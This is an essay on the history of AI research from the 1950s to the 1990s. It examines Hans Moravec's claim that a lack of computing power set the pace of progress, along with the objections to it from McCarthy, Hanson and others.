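# The argument that AI research stagnated for lack of computing power

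## Computing power and AI research from the 1950s to the 1990s

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make computers do things that take intelligence in people, such as proving a theorem, following a conversation or finding a way across a cluttered room. Research under that name began in the mid-1950s, and for the next four decades it progressed much more slowly than its founders had expected. One explanation, which the roboticist Hans Moravec put forward in 1976 and defended for decades, is that computers were far too weak.

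In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), AI founders John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and their colleagues requested money for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. They conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They thought ten well-chosen scientists could make "a significant advance" on at least one of the main problems in two months. McCarthy and Minsky were then young mathematicians, and they later led the AI laboratories at Stanford and MIT.

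Twenty years into AI research, the results were uneven. Moravec (1978), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, reported that programs played chess like good amateurs and did symbolic algebra better in many ways than most people trained in it. The worst disappointments were in seeing, hearing and common sense, which people manage without effort. Twenty years later, Moravec still wrote that computers had "barely matched insect mentality".

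### Speed, memory and training

Moravec measured a computer's speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An instruction is one elementary step, such as adding two ten-digit numbers or storing the result. His later magazine article *Rise of the Robots* gave the speed of the machines readily available to robotics researchers in the 1970s and 1980s as about 1 MIPS, and that of an ordinary Apple laptop at the time of writing as about 10,000. Bin picking, in which a program uses camera images to find an object in a jumble of others, illustrates the difference. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated that the task takes a 10-MIPS machine about an hour. That is about 36 billion instructions, which would take a 1-MIPS machine ten hours and the laptop under four seconds.

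MIPS is a rough measure, because one machine's instruction may do more work than another's. For programs that consist mostly of arithmetic, researchers now count floating-point operations, which are operations such as addition and multiplication on numbers with a fractional part. They measure the total work in a computation in floating-point operations (FLOP) and a machine's speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOPS). A machine running at a billion FLOPS takes a thousand seconds to do a trillion FLOP.

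A computer's speed determines how long a program takes, and its memory determines whether the program fits. In the 1950s, much of the work on Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's first theorem-proving program fell to the programmer Clifford Shaw, who had to fit it into the computer's tiny memory. Memory and speed also have to grow together. Moravec divided memory by speed to get the time a computer needs to run once through everything it holds; one megabyte per MIPS gives one second. The original Macintosh of 1984, with half a MIPS and an eighth of a megabyte, needed a quarter of a second. It felt quick but could run only small programs. The last model with that processor, which Moravec called "intolerably slow", had four megabytes and needed eight seconds.

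Training a learning program, which means adjusting it on examples before it is used, can take millions of times more computation than running it once. Suppose a program has a million adjustable numbers, each of which requires one multiplication and one addition per answer. One answer then takes 2 million FLOP, or two seconds on a machine that runs at a million FLOPS. Training the program on 60,000 examples, going through the whole set fifty times, requires 3 million answers. Working out the corrections roughly triples the computation for each answer, so the total is 18 trillion FLOP, or about seven months on the same machine. But someone has to do this only once and can use a bigger computer, so a machine may be fast enough to run a program that nobody could have trained on it. Moravec noted that companies had trained the speech programs of the 1990s over months or years, while every customer's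 copy was "born" fully educated.

### Symbols, search and neural networks

Most of the field's leaders worked on symbolic AI, meaning programs that reason by manipulating explicit symbols according to rules written by people. Newell and Simon's Logic Theorist of 1956, for example, proved theorems from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon (1976) gave the approach its best-known statement. They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that combines symbols, which are physical patterns, into expressions and has processes for creating, modifying, reproducing and destroying those expressions. They proposed that such a system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". By "sufficient" they meant that people could organize any symbol system "of sufficient size" to show general intelligence.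 The hypothesis does not specify that size, so its supporters could disagree about whether the computers of the day were big enough.

A symbolic program usually solved its problem by search. It started from a given state, such as a chess position or a set of axioms, listed the possible next steps, then the steps possible after each of those, and so on until it reached the goal. With ten options at every step, there are a million sequences of six steps and a trillion of twelve. Because of this growth, known as the combinatorial explosion, programmers relied on heuristics, which the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) calls "efficient but fallible rules of thumb". Others limited the world that the program had to deal with. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, written for a 1971 thesis at MIT, answered typed English questions about a simulated table of toy blocks, and its dialogue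 impressed a generation of students. The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, that Winograd later admitted he had carefully scripted the dialogue and said that the program never worked reliably even on blocks.

A neural network learns from examples instead of following written rules. It consists of many simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the products and passes on a result that depends on the sum. A training procedure changes the weights to bring the network's outputs closer to the right answers. The idea is as old as the field. "Neuron nets" were on the Dartmouth agenda, Minsky had written a doctoral thesis about them, and Frank Rosenblatt built the most important early ones, called perceptrons, with money from the US Navy. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book that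 proved limits on simple versions, and funding for such research soon shrank to almost nothing. Elaine Rich's widely used 1983 AI textbook dismissed the whole approach in two sentences.

### Booms and funding cuts

Popular histories somewhat exaggerate the early optimism. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, went back to the original texts. Simon did predict in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years (it took forty), and Minsky did write in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. But Minsky denied making the most notorious forecast, printed in *Life* magazine in 1970, that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years. Many of these leaders' colleagues were also less hopeful than they were. In a 1972 survey of 67 British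 and American computer scientists in or near the field, only 27% expected adult human-level machines within twenty years, while 42% thought it would take more than fifty.

The US military funded most American AI research. In 1962 the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), opened a computing office that turned a few small projects into a large field, concentrated at MIT, Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon University. For about a decade it asked researchers for little in return. Official support weakened in stages. In 1966 an official committee saw no prospect of useful machine translation of scientific texts, and the US government cancelled its translation projects. The Mansfield Amendment of 1969 restricted the Defense Department to funding research with a direct military use. In 1973 the applied mathematician James Lighthill wrote a sceptical survey for the British research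 council, and DARPA moved money out of robotics and towards specific missions. DARPA also ended a five-year speech programme that had cost $3 million a year, and did not fund the planned follow-up.

Many accounts call the years from 1974 to 1980 the first "AI winter". Haigh disputes this in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM. Membership of the main American AI interest group rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, and funding cuts probably hurt a handful of famous laboratories far more than the field as a whole. Membership is a poor measure of scientific progress, but it is relevant to the argument about computing power. If the number of researchers triples while the money for machines does not, each researcher has less computing power than falling prices would suggest. Moravec's history of the period depends on this kind of dilution.

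Funding for AI returned in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. An early one, DENDRAL, begun at Stanford in 1965, worked out the structure of organic molecules from laboratory measurements. Businesses became interested because of XCON, which checked and completed orders for the computer maker DEC. XCON started with 480 rules, and DEC said that it and a related system saved the company more than $40 million a year. Japan announced a ten-year plan for intelligent computers in 1981, and in 1983 DARPA committed $1 billion over ten years to its Strategic Computing programme. According to the National Research Council, total US federal spending on AI rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988.

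The boom was already failing by then. Companies that had bought expert systems to replace scarce experts found that they had to hire new experts to maintain them; DEC had 59 technical staff doing this in 1989. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) lists the usual complaints, which do not include slowness: the systems were unreliable at the edges of their knowledge, lacked common sense, could not learn, coped badly with uncertainty and cost too much to build and maintain. This seems to count against Moravec's explanation, although the inability to learn may have come from a shortage of computing power, since training requires so much of it. Strategic Computing is also a problem for his explanation. According to Haigh, the programme was based on the assumption that existing methods for vision, language and expert systems would be ready for large-scale use once the hardware improved,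 and DARPA gave up its self-driving land vehicle at the end of 1987. On Moravec's figures, though, hardware had not improved nearly enough by then for this to be a fair test.

According to Haigh, the real AI winter began in these years and lasted two decades. Haigh is describing AI's funding and reputation, but its technical progress followed a different course. Moravec saw a "spring thaw" from 1990 on, as programs began to read print and recognize speech and robots drove across the country.

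### Hardware, ideas or knowledge

Moravec, who was a doctoral student of McCarthy's at Stanford before moving to Carnegie Mellon in 1980, came to the question through robot vision. He worked on stereoscopic vision, which judges distance by comparing two camera views. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that it quickly became obvious in the early 1970s that the laboratory's mainframe was hugely inadequate for even a simple version in real time. This led him to the hardware-first view that available computing power sets the pace of AI, and that workable methods follow once the power is there.

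McCarthy held the opposite, ideas-first view that existing computers were fast enough but nobody yet understood how to program them. The Dartmouth proposal had already said that the machines of 1955 might be too small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but that "the major obstacle is not lack of machine capacity". In 1977 McCarthy told a reporter that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", and that the Einsteins had to come first.

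The view that AI programs mainly needed more knowledge developed alongside expert systems. Edward Feigenbaum, who led the work on DENDRAL, argued that programs failed because they contained too little knowledge of their subject, and that a few hundred well-chosen rules would enable a program to perform at a professional level. Douglas Lenat applied the same view to common sense, which he thought required far more knowledge. He estimated that writing down an encyclopedia's worth of knowledge would take about 2,000 person-years, and in the 1980s he started the Cyc project to do it.

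If an AI laboratory in 1970 had been given a computer a thousand times faster than its own, Moravec's argument implies that its researchers would soon have found, largely by trial and error, programs that could see and hear tolerably well. McCarthy would have expected them to run the same inadequate programs a thousand times faster. Feigenbaum and Lenat would have expected the programs to have as little knowledge to reason with as before.

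Progress in speech recognition required both faster computers and a better method. In the late 1970s James and Janet Baker, working at IBM, had a program that recognized continuous speech from a vocabulary of 1,000 words, but an IBM mainframe took roughly an hour to decode one sentence. In 1997 their own company, Dragon Systems, sold a dictation program for desktop computers with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. The Bakers had needed faster machines to get there, but they had also needed their statistical method, which had outperformed the hand-written rules of English that most of their colleagues used.

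Which explanation is right affects how well AI progress can be predicted, because hardware is much easier to forecast than insight. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, wrote that the arrival of intelligent machines is "paced by the growth of computing power", so he could extend a chart of computer prices to estimate a date, which fell in the 2020s. McCarthy, who thought AI needed insights from people of Einstein's calibre, could say only that it would take between five and 500 years. Moravec's method also required a guess about budgets. In 1974 he thought that ten years would be enough, given an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme. By the mid-1980s it was clear that nobody would fund such an effort, and he instead based his forecast on when the necessary computing power would cost $10,000, which he expected around 2020 or 2030.

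## Moravec's case that computing power set the pace

Moravec first made the argument at length in a May 1976 essay, *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*. It rests on four premises: intelligence is not exceptionally hard to build, because evolution built it more than once; the computers in AI laboratories were about a million times too weak to match a human brain; this shortage slowed research and drew people into the wrong problems; and electronics was getting cheaper so quickly that the shortage could end within ten years. The fourth premise proved wrong. By 1998 Moravec had replaced it with a historical explanation of why AI programs had gained so little from thirty years of better computers, but he kept the other three.

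### Evolution as evidence

Octopuses and squid evolved large brains and image-forming eyes separately from vertebrates. Their last common ancestor with vertebrates was something like a hydra, with a primitive net of nerves. Moravec described a film in which an octopus, after several failed attempts, opened a sealed fishbowl by pulling out the cork and ate the lobster inside. Most birds do better than most mammals at certain learning tasks, and they use parts of the forebrain that mammals lack. Moravec thought that if evolution, which has no foresight, produced intelligence by several routes, engineers should be able to produce it too.

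Moravec expected engineers to build intelligent machines the way evolution built animals, by combining small assemblies into larger ones, as cells formed organs and organs formed animals. Searching for the best arrangement of all the parts at once takes effort that grows exponentially with the number of parts. Building in stages takes effort that grows roughly in proportion to the number of stages. The result is less efficient than an ideal design, but it arrives much sooner. Octopuses and crows are good evidence that evolution can produce clever animals repeatedly, but they are weaker evidence about mathematics, which only people have developed as far as anyone knows.

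### Two estimates of the shortage

Moravec's first estimate compared a computer with human vision. It started from a simple operator, an elementary image-processing step applied to every point of a picture. For example, an operator might subtract the average brightness of the surroundings from each point to make edges stand out. The PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, needed at least ten seconds to apply one such operator to a picture of 256 by 256 points, even with carefully hand-written machine code. A picture of a million points is about sixteen times as large, so it would take about 160 seconds.

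The human optic nerve has a million fibres, so Moravec treated each image in the eye as having a million points. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that carries out one simple operation, and he assumed that it applies a thousand operators to every image. The eye handles about ten images a second. Human vision therefore applies 10,000 million-point operators a second, while the PDP-10 applied one every 160 seconds:

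10,000 × 160 = 1.6 million

Moravec cut the gap by a factor of ten because a program might not need every operator at every point, and he called the remainder "a mere 100,000" PDP-10s.

His second estimate used a measure of computing that would apply to any device. He based it on unpredictability: a stone computes almost nothing, because anyone can say what state it will be in next. If a device can move to any of N equally likely states in t seconds, its computing power in bits per second is

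log₂ N / t

In one microsecond a PDP-10 could carry out one of 2⁵ instructions, using one of 2⁴ registers and one of 2¹⁸ memory locations. That makes 2²⁷ possibilities, or 27 bits per microsecond, which is 27 million bits a second. But many sequences of instructions have the same result, because their order often does not matter. Correcting for this reduced the figure to 8.5 million, and Moravec put the total with disk drives at no more than 10 million. For the brain, he assumed 40 billion neurons that can each switch between firing and not firing once a millisecond. The result was 40 trillion bits a second, which he described as about a million times the computer's maximum.

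The second estimate favors the brain because Moravec reduced the computer's figure for redundancy but let all 40 billion neurons change independently. If groups of neurons usually fire together, the brain's figure should be lower. He also calculated that a processor made of 100,000 components, each switching in 100 nanoseconds, could reach a trillion bits a second, one-fortieth of the brain's figure, if someone rewired it for every new task. The millionfold shortage therefore applies to general-purpose computers running ordinary programs, which were the computers researchers had. Moravec estimated that sharing such a machine with other users and programming in a convenient language could leave one person with 10,000 bits a second, far below the machine's maximum.

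### Flight and the cost of scarcity

Moravec explained the effect of the shortage by comparing AI with flight. Birds, bats and insects had always shown that flight was possible. But he wrote that it is "heartbreakingly difficult" with too little power for the weight, and gave Samuel Langley's steam-powered aircraft as an example. With enough power, he wrote, even a shingle will fly. Engineers can then learn more about lift and turbulence by flying bad aeroplanes and improving them. He thought AI researchers were instead trying to work out the best possible aeroplane from first principles.

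The history of flight also contains a counterexample. Langley's full-sized machine of 1903 had a petrol engine of about 50 horsepower, and it fell into the Potomac River. Days later the Wright brothers flew with about 12 horsepower, after learning to control an aircraft by flying gliders. Flight required an adequate engine, but beyond that point a better understanding of control helped more than extra power.

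Moravec wrote that researchers knew a brute-force solution to most problems, one that relies on sheer quantity of computation, but that their machines were too slow to run it. They had to look for methods that needed less computation, "even where there is no evidence that they exist". A researcher who fails to find such a method cannot tell whether it is hard to find or does not exist. With more computing power, people could test rival schemes. Better computers would also run better programming tools, which would speed up the next round of research. McCarthy, in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), called the claim about known brute-force solutions "simply false".

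A lack of computing power slowed Moravec's own research. He was writing a program to steer a vehicle around obstacles using a television camera, and in the 1978 version of his essay he reported that it took several minutes to process each image. He often needed tens of images to find out whether a change had helped, so a single test took hours. Many promising ideas would have slowed the program by another factor of ten or a hundred, stretching a test to days or weeks. One was to take pictures more often than every two feet, which needed very little extra programming and was "almost certain to improve things", but he could not reasonably try it. This is strong evidence that slow computers held back robot vision, where every experiment means processing many images. It is weaker evidence about conversation or common sense, where researchers often did not know what program they would run on a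 faster machine.

Moravec offered several reasons why so few researchers complained about the shortage of computing power. Many early researchers suspected that their machines were too small, he wrote, but hoped that clever mathematics and better hardware would soon make up the difference. Later they avoided the subject, partly because they feared that funders would decide AI was impractical. He also accused the field's leaders of "scientific snobbery". They wanted AI to resemble theoretical physics, with laws of intelligence to discover, and looked down on the suggestion that its problems were mostly about engineering and scale. He asked what would have become of space travel if the rocket pioneers had looked for universal laws of rocket construction before building any rockets.

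Moravec argued in 1978 that AI laboratories used weaker computers than they had to. The largest scientific machines cost about $10 million and were about 100 times as fast as a PDP-10, which had cost about half a million dollars when new. A laboratory with enough money could therefore have bought five times as much speed for each dollar.

### A million dollars in ten years

The essay ended with a plan to reach human equivalence by connecting many small computers. The price of electronics had fallen tenfold every five years since 1950. Moravec expected it to fall a hundredfold in the next five years, as manufacturers put microprocessors into cars and washing machines, and tenfold in the five after that. He estimated that $1,000 in 1976 already bought a small computer somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10. A million dollars would buy a thousand of these, and in ten years it would buy the equivalent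 of a million, which was his figure for human equivalence. He devoted much of the essay to a switching network that would let any processor send a message to any other within microseconds, and to programming languages for such a machine.

Moravec's forecast of how much computing power a million dollars would buy was about 600 times too high. In the table of computers he published in 1998, the best value for 1986 is a personal computer with about half a MIPS for $500. A million dollars' worth of them would have provided about 1,100 MIPS, equal to some 1,600 PDP-10s.

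His estimate of what a brain requires also grew. Moravec recalled that he put it at about a trillion operations a second in the early 1970s and ten trillion in the mid-1980s. By the late 1990s he had reached 100 trillion, or 100 million MIPS. The later figures start from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, whose function is better understood than that of most of the brain. It detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each such detection, so matching the retina takes

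100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 1 billion instructions a second,

or 1,000 MIPS. In *The Universal Robot*, an earlier account of the calculation, Moravec noted that this was the power of a Cray 2, then one of the world's fastest supercomputers. A human brain has about 100,000 times the volume of a retina, and multiplying by that gives 100 million MIPS.

The weak step in Moravec's estimate is the one from retina to brain. Anders Sandberg, commenting on the 1998 paper, objected that the retina is unusually regular and highly optimized. His own rough count of signals passing between groups of neurons in the cortex came to 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Scaling by the number of neurons instead of by volume gives a lower figure, perhaps 1 to 10 million MIPS. Moravec preferred volume because evolution can as easily make one large neuron as two small ones, and he conceded that the retina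 might be either more or less efficient than average tissue. This uncertainty greatly affects predictions of when computers will match people, but it matters much less for explaining why AI made slow progress, because a 1-MIPS computer was a thousand times too slow to do the work of the retina alone.

### Thirty years at one MIPS

By 1998 Moravec had to explain why computers in general had improved so much while AI programs had not. Under the heading "False Start", Moravec wrote that research on intelligent machines had "marked time" for thirty of its first fifty years. From 1960 to 1990 general computing power grew a hundred-thousandfold, but the power available to AI programs "barely budged from 1 MIPS". What changed was the price of the machines:

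| Period | Typical AI computer | Approximate price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | IBM 704 | Similar to a 1990s supercomputer | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | A few million dollars | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | $500,000 to $1 million | Just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | About 1 MIPS |
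| 1990 | Cheap personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

In the 1950s the few AI centres had the largest computers of the day. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the US government kept funding the field in case it suddenly succeeded, but provided only enough money for medium-sized machines. In the 1970s the laboratories made do with ageing equipment. Stanford got a 1.5-MIPS computer late in the decade as a gift from the manufacturer. During the 1980s the money went into more computers instead of faster ones, until every researcher had a workstation. By Moravec's 1976 estimate of the loss from sharing, having a machine to oneself was a gain of about a factor of ten, but his MIPS figures do not include it.

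If the 1-MIPS figure is right, AI research missed most of the benefit of the hundred-thousandfold improvement in computing because the improvement went mainly into lower prices. Moravec put the early AI machines at $10 million each, and by 1990 the price had fallen ten-thousandfold. After that, prices could hardly fall further, so the gains started to go into speed. The power available to an AI program doubled every year, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998. The caption to Moravec's chart of these machines, *The big freeze* (1998), lists chess, oil exploration and intelligence gathering as exceptions, because these fields had kept access to the largest computers.

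Moravec (2003) blamed the freeze mainly on lack of money, but thought researchers' beliefs contributed too. In *Robots, After All*, he wrote that most people in AI laboratories thought 1 MIPS was enough for any human skill, given the right program. He traced this opinion to the 1950s, when one computer did the arithmetic of thousands of clerks and so looked far more powerful than a brain. He argued that arithmetic is a misleading test because people are extraordinarily bad at it; even with tens of billions of neurons, they can barely process one digit a second. A brain rewired into 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second, would be a million times faster than a 1-MIPS computer.

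The same article gives an economic reason why robotics researchers did not borrow a supercomputer. A robot's computer could at best replace a human driver, whose work was worth perhaps $10 an hour, while supercomputer time cost at least $500 an hour. This explains why nobody would have put such a robot to work, but not why nobody used a supercomputer to test the method. By Moravec's 1976 argument, that was the kind of experiment the field needed most.

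Moravec's best example of abstract reasoning on the new machines is a program called EQP. In 1996, after running for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer, it proved an algebra conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. At 1 MIPS, the same run would have taken nearly five years. Researchers with an older machine would have had to commit it to a single problem for years, with no assurance of a proof.

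### What vision programs did at each speed

Moravec's most direct evidence for a link between speed and ability came from his own field. In the 1998 paper, Moravec summarized thirty years of computer vision as a ladder:

| Speed | What a vision program could do in real time | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MIPS | Track a white line or spot on a mottled background | Simple line-following robots |
| 10 MIPS | Follow complex patches of grey | Smart bombs, cruise missiles, early self-driving vans |
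| 100 MIPS | Follow moderately unpredictable features, such as roads | The long road trips of Carnegie Mellon's Navlab vehicles |
| 1,000 MIPS | Build a coarse three-dimensional picture of the surroundings | Programs using paired cameras, including Moravec's |

He put the next step, bin picking, at 10,000 MIPS. He had no data beyond that. He said research careers were too short and computer memories too small for much more elaborate experiments.

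Robots' performance improved along with the hardware. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, recalled that around 1980 the Stanford Cart, a vehicle he had worked on as a student, took five hours to cross 30 metres of obstacles. In the early 1990s, robots with 10 MIPS mapped corridors as they drove along them. The programs also changed. At 1 MIPS, the best ones were small and carefully hand-crafted for efficiency. At 100 MIPS, they weighed camera images against so many hypotheses, with so many adjustable numbers, that learning programs set the numbers better than programmers could. On this account, faster hardware sped up the old methods and also made learning methods practical for the first time.

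Speed and ability rose together on the ladder, but vision researchers also had more experience and better methods at each step. Moravec's own work shows how much a better method could contribute. In the 1980s his laboratory found a way to combine many unreliable sensor readings into a map by dividing the space around the robot into cells and accumulating evidence on whether each was empty or occupied. This worked in two dimensions, but a three-dimensional version seemed to need far too much computation. Then in 1992 he found "economies of scale and other tricks" that reduced the computation a hundredfold. With computing power doubling every year, hardware alone would have taken nearly seven years to provide the same gain.

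The hardware was still essential. At 1,000 MIPS, the improved program processed more than one glimpse of a room per second. At 1 MIPS, each glimpse would have taken up to a quarter of an hour, or about a day without the tricks. Ideas and hardware could partly substitute for each other here, but the robot needed both to move at walking pace.

### Necessary, pacing or nearly sufficient

These writings contain three claims of increasing strength. The first is that greater power was necessary, since no program could have matched human sight or hearing on the computers of 1970. The second is that power set the pace of progress, because researchers found workable methods about as fast as the hardware could use them. The third is that power was nearly sufficient, so that ordinary trial and error would supply the rest without any major discovery. Włodzisław Duch, a Polish researcher who commented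 on the 1998 paper, accepted the first claim but rejected the other two, calling speed "just one necessary condition" and the proper structure of an intelligent machine the other.

Moravec replied to Duch by asking whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A human brain is only about 1,000 times as large as a mouse's, while AI's computers had been about a hundred million times too weak. This is a good argument that computing power was necessary, but it does not show that power was enough. Moravec's 1976 essay notes that elephants have brains about six times the size of a human's, and killer whales seven times, which is awkward for the view that power was enough. He was willing to believe that some such animals were individually cleverer than people. Anyone who does not believe this must conclude that a brain's organization matters as well as its size.

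Moravec most consistently defended the claim that computing power was the pacing factor, a phrase he used twice in the 1998 discussion. His forecasts depend on this claim. He also often leaned towards the view that enough power would be nearly sufficient. In 1976 he wrote that "with enough power anything will fly", and in 2000 that his route to intelligent robots "demands no great theories or insights (helpful though they can be)". His reason was again evolution, which had produced human intelligence in small steps through a chain of animals that each survived in its own time. By his estimate, this took no more than 10¹⁸ survival experiments, including all the failures. A million robots each making one trial a second would need about 30,000 years to run that many, so blind search would be far too slow. Power could therefore be nearly sufficient only if engineers chose their trials far better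 than evolution did. Moravec thought they would, because people can predict the results of simple experiments and copy some of nature's answers.

### Trading researchers for computers

The economist Robin Hanson made Moravec clarify how far he would take the argument. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Hanson asked whose computer set the pace of AI research. If it was the typical researcher's, funders could speed up AI by firing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. If it was the fastest computer anyone in the field could use, Moravec had to show that its power had also not grown from 1960 to 1990.

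Moravec answered that giving all the equipment to 1% of AI sites would have increased the power at each a hundredfold, "about a seven year advantage", but would probably have cost the field 90% of its funding through political fallout. Hanson replied that by Moravec's logic this would still be an improvement, since each remaining site would have ten times as much money as before. Moravec then conceded that if someone handed 100 teraops to a few researchers overnight, "other bottlenecks would come to the fore". A hundred teraops is 100 million MIPS, his own estimate of the power of a human brain. He therefore accepted that researchers with a computer as powerful as a brain would still have substantial work to do, which rules out the simplest form of near-sufficiency. But he still thought that power set the pace "under current circumstances".

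Moravec had also acknowledged to Hanson that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs trillions of operations a second "as well as Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". Hanson asked whether faster computers would help gather that knowledge faster. Moravec did not answer directly, but he agreed that larger AI systems would need much more experimentation and data gathering than anyone had yet attempted.

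A few days later he offered a simple model. A researcher costs $100,000 a year, and so does a workstation. In year 1 the workstation provides 100 MIPS, human-level AI needs 100 million, and the cost of computing halves every year. The required millionfold increase takes about twenty doublings, so 1,000 researchers with one workstation each must wait until year 20. With fewer researchers, each can have a larger computer:

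| Researchers | Computing power for each | Year in which the power is sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | One workstation | 20 |
| 500 | 2 times as much | 19 |
| 125 | 8 times as much | 17 |
| 10 | 100 times as much | 14 |

Each date is the earliest that human-level AI could arrive, because researchers must also make all the necessary discoveries by then. Moravec did not believe that ten people could manage enough trial and error in fourteen years. He wrote that many contributions depend on luck, and that "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". So in his model, hardware sets the pace only while there are enough researchers to keep up with it.

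The model also shows why Moravec preferred to wait. Firing 99% of the field gains six years at most, because computing power grows in proportion to spending but exponentially with time. The gain is larger when computers improve more slowly. In the 1960s and 1970s, when by his figures power doubled only every two years, the same hundredfold concentration of equipment would have gained about thirteen years. Hanson's question is therefore harder to answer for the decades of stagnation than for 1998.

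Hanson called the model a start, but wrote that to complete it Moravec would need to say how many trials AI required, what each cost, and how the rate of successful trials depended on the numbers of people and machines. In the model, researchers can make discoveries while they wait for the hardware. But Moravec's 1976 essay implies that people learn which methods work by running them, and each of his own tests of the vehicle program had taken hours. If the most useful experiments need nearly the full power of a brain, most discoveries will come late, however many researchers start early. Hanson drew the extreme conclusion that if adding researchers never made each one less productive, the best plan would be to stop research at once and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

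## The view that ideas were missing: McCarthy, Minsky and Lighthill

Moravec finished his essay on 12 May 1976, and within three weeks McCarthy had written a page of objections, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*. McCarthy doubted that AI researchers' existing ideas would produce human-level intelligence or vision even on a computer a billion times as powerful as theirs, a thousand times more than Moravec was asking for. McCarthy also thought that the computers of 1976, "well enough programmed", could achieve human-level intelligence and "perhaps" human-level vision.

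McCarthy then conceded that the shortest path to AI "may well include the million-fold increase in processing power" that Moravec proposed. A faster computer might be the quickest way to discover the right program, even if that program could then run on a slower one. This is consistent with much of Moravec's claim that computing power set the pace of AI research. But McCarthy did not accept that researchers already had the methods and lacked only the machines. Moravec nevertheless repeated his sentence about "known brute force solutions" word for word in the 1978 version of the essay.

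Moravec estimated that the brain was a million times as powerful as a computer. He argued that networks of neurons must have overwhelming advantages, since nearly all animals have them. McCarthy replied that animals have only what evolution could reach, and that "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution". If McCarthy was right, the brain's computing power shows only how much evolution's design uses, and an engineer's design might match the brain with far less. Moravec partly agreed. He supposed that machines equivalent to people but "vastly smaller and more efficient" were physically possible, and that evolution had not had the time or space to produce them, but he expected inefficient designs to come first.

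### Why nobody could show a slow solution

McCarthy's sharpest objection used Moravec's own figures. Moravec had estimated that a PDP-10 took 160 seconds to apply one simple operation to a million-point picture, and that human vision applies about a thousand such operations to every picture. A full analysis of one picture would therefore take

1,000 × 160 = 160,000 seconds,

or about 44 hours. The KL-10, a newer model about five times as fast, would need 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours. McCarthy pointed out that Moravec had already used several times 160,000 seconds of computer time. If anyone knew a brute-force solution to vision, they could start it in the evening and read the result the next morning. Such a program would be useless for steering a vehicle, but it would prove that only speed was missing. Nobody had one.

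Moravec's essay suggests two replies. The first is that the computer had too little memory, but this does not explain why there was no demonstration. Moravec had written that a million-point picture would take 160 seconds "if storage constraints permitted it". At eight bits per point, such a picture takes up 8 million of the roughly 9.4 million bits in the PDP-10's main memory. But the laboratory's disk could transfer 6.4 million bits a second, so a program could have read the picture in strips and written the results back in a few seconds, far less time than the operation itself would take. McCarthy could also have settled for a smaller picture. One of 256 by 256 points needs only half a million bits, and the KL-10 could have put it through all thousand operations in 33 minutes. People can recognize a face or a chair in a picture that coarse.

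The other reply is that research takes many trials, since a researcher who does not yet know the thousand operations must find them by experiment. A thousand trials on one small picture would have taken the KL-10 about 23 days. But a change that helps with one picture may hurt with the next, and Moravec often needed tens of images to judge a change. With thirty small pictures per trial, the thousand trials would take nearly two years, or nearly twenty years for a researcher who got a tenth of a shared machine. Pictures of a million points would take about sixteen times as long. The computer time that McCarthy cited against Moravec would have been enough for only a few full-sized runs.

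Learning the operations from examples would have taken far longer. The KL-10 would have needed nearly four years to process 60,000 small pictures once. Processing them fifty times and calculating the corrections would have taken about 570 years.

McCarthy's objection refutes the claim that researchers knew how to solve vision by brute force, because anyone who knew how could have demonstrated it in one long run on a slow computer. It is much weaker against the claim that slow computers delayed the discovery of a solution. The lack of a demonstration is consistent with both men's explanations, that researchers lacked the right program and that they lacked the computer time to find it by trial and error.

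### Thinking time and computer time

McCarthy did not change his mind as computers improved. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) wrote that, in his opinion, the computers of thirty years earlier, roughly the machines he and Moravec had argued about, were "fast enough if only we knew how to program them". He added that most AI researchers thought the field needed new fundamental ideas.

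As evidence, McCarthy noted that programs had some abilities that children do not normally develop until their teens, but lacked others that two-year-olds have. He argued that programmers understood the mechanisms behind the first kind of ability well enough to write them down, but did not understand those behind the second. Moravec could explain much of the same pattern by computing power, since evolution has specially wired people for tasks such as seeing, so these tasks need the most computation to imitate.

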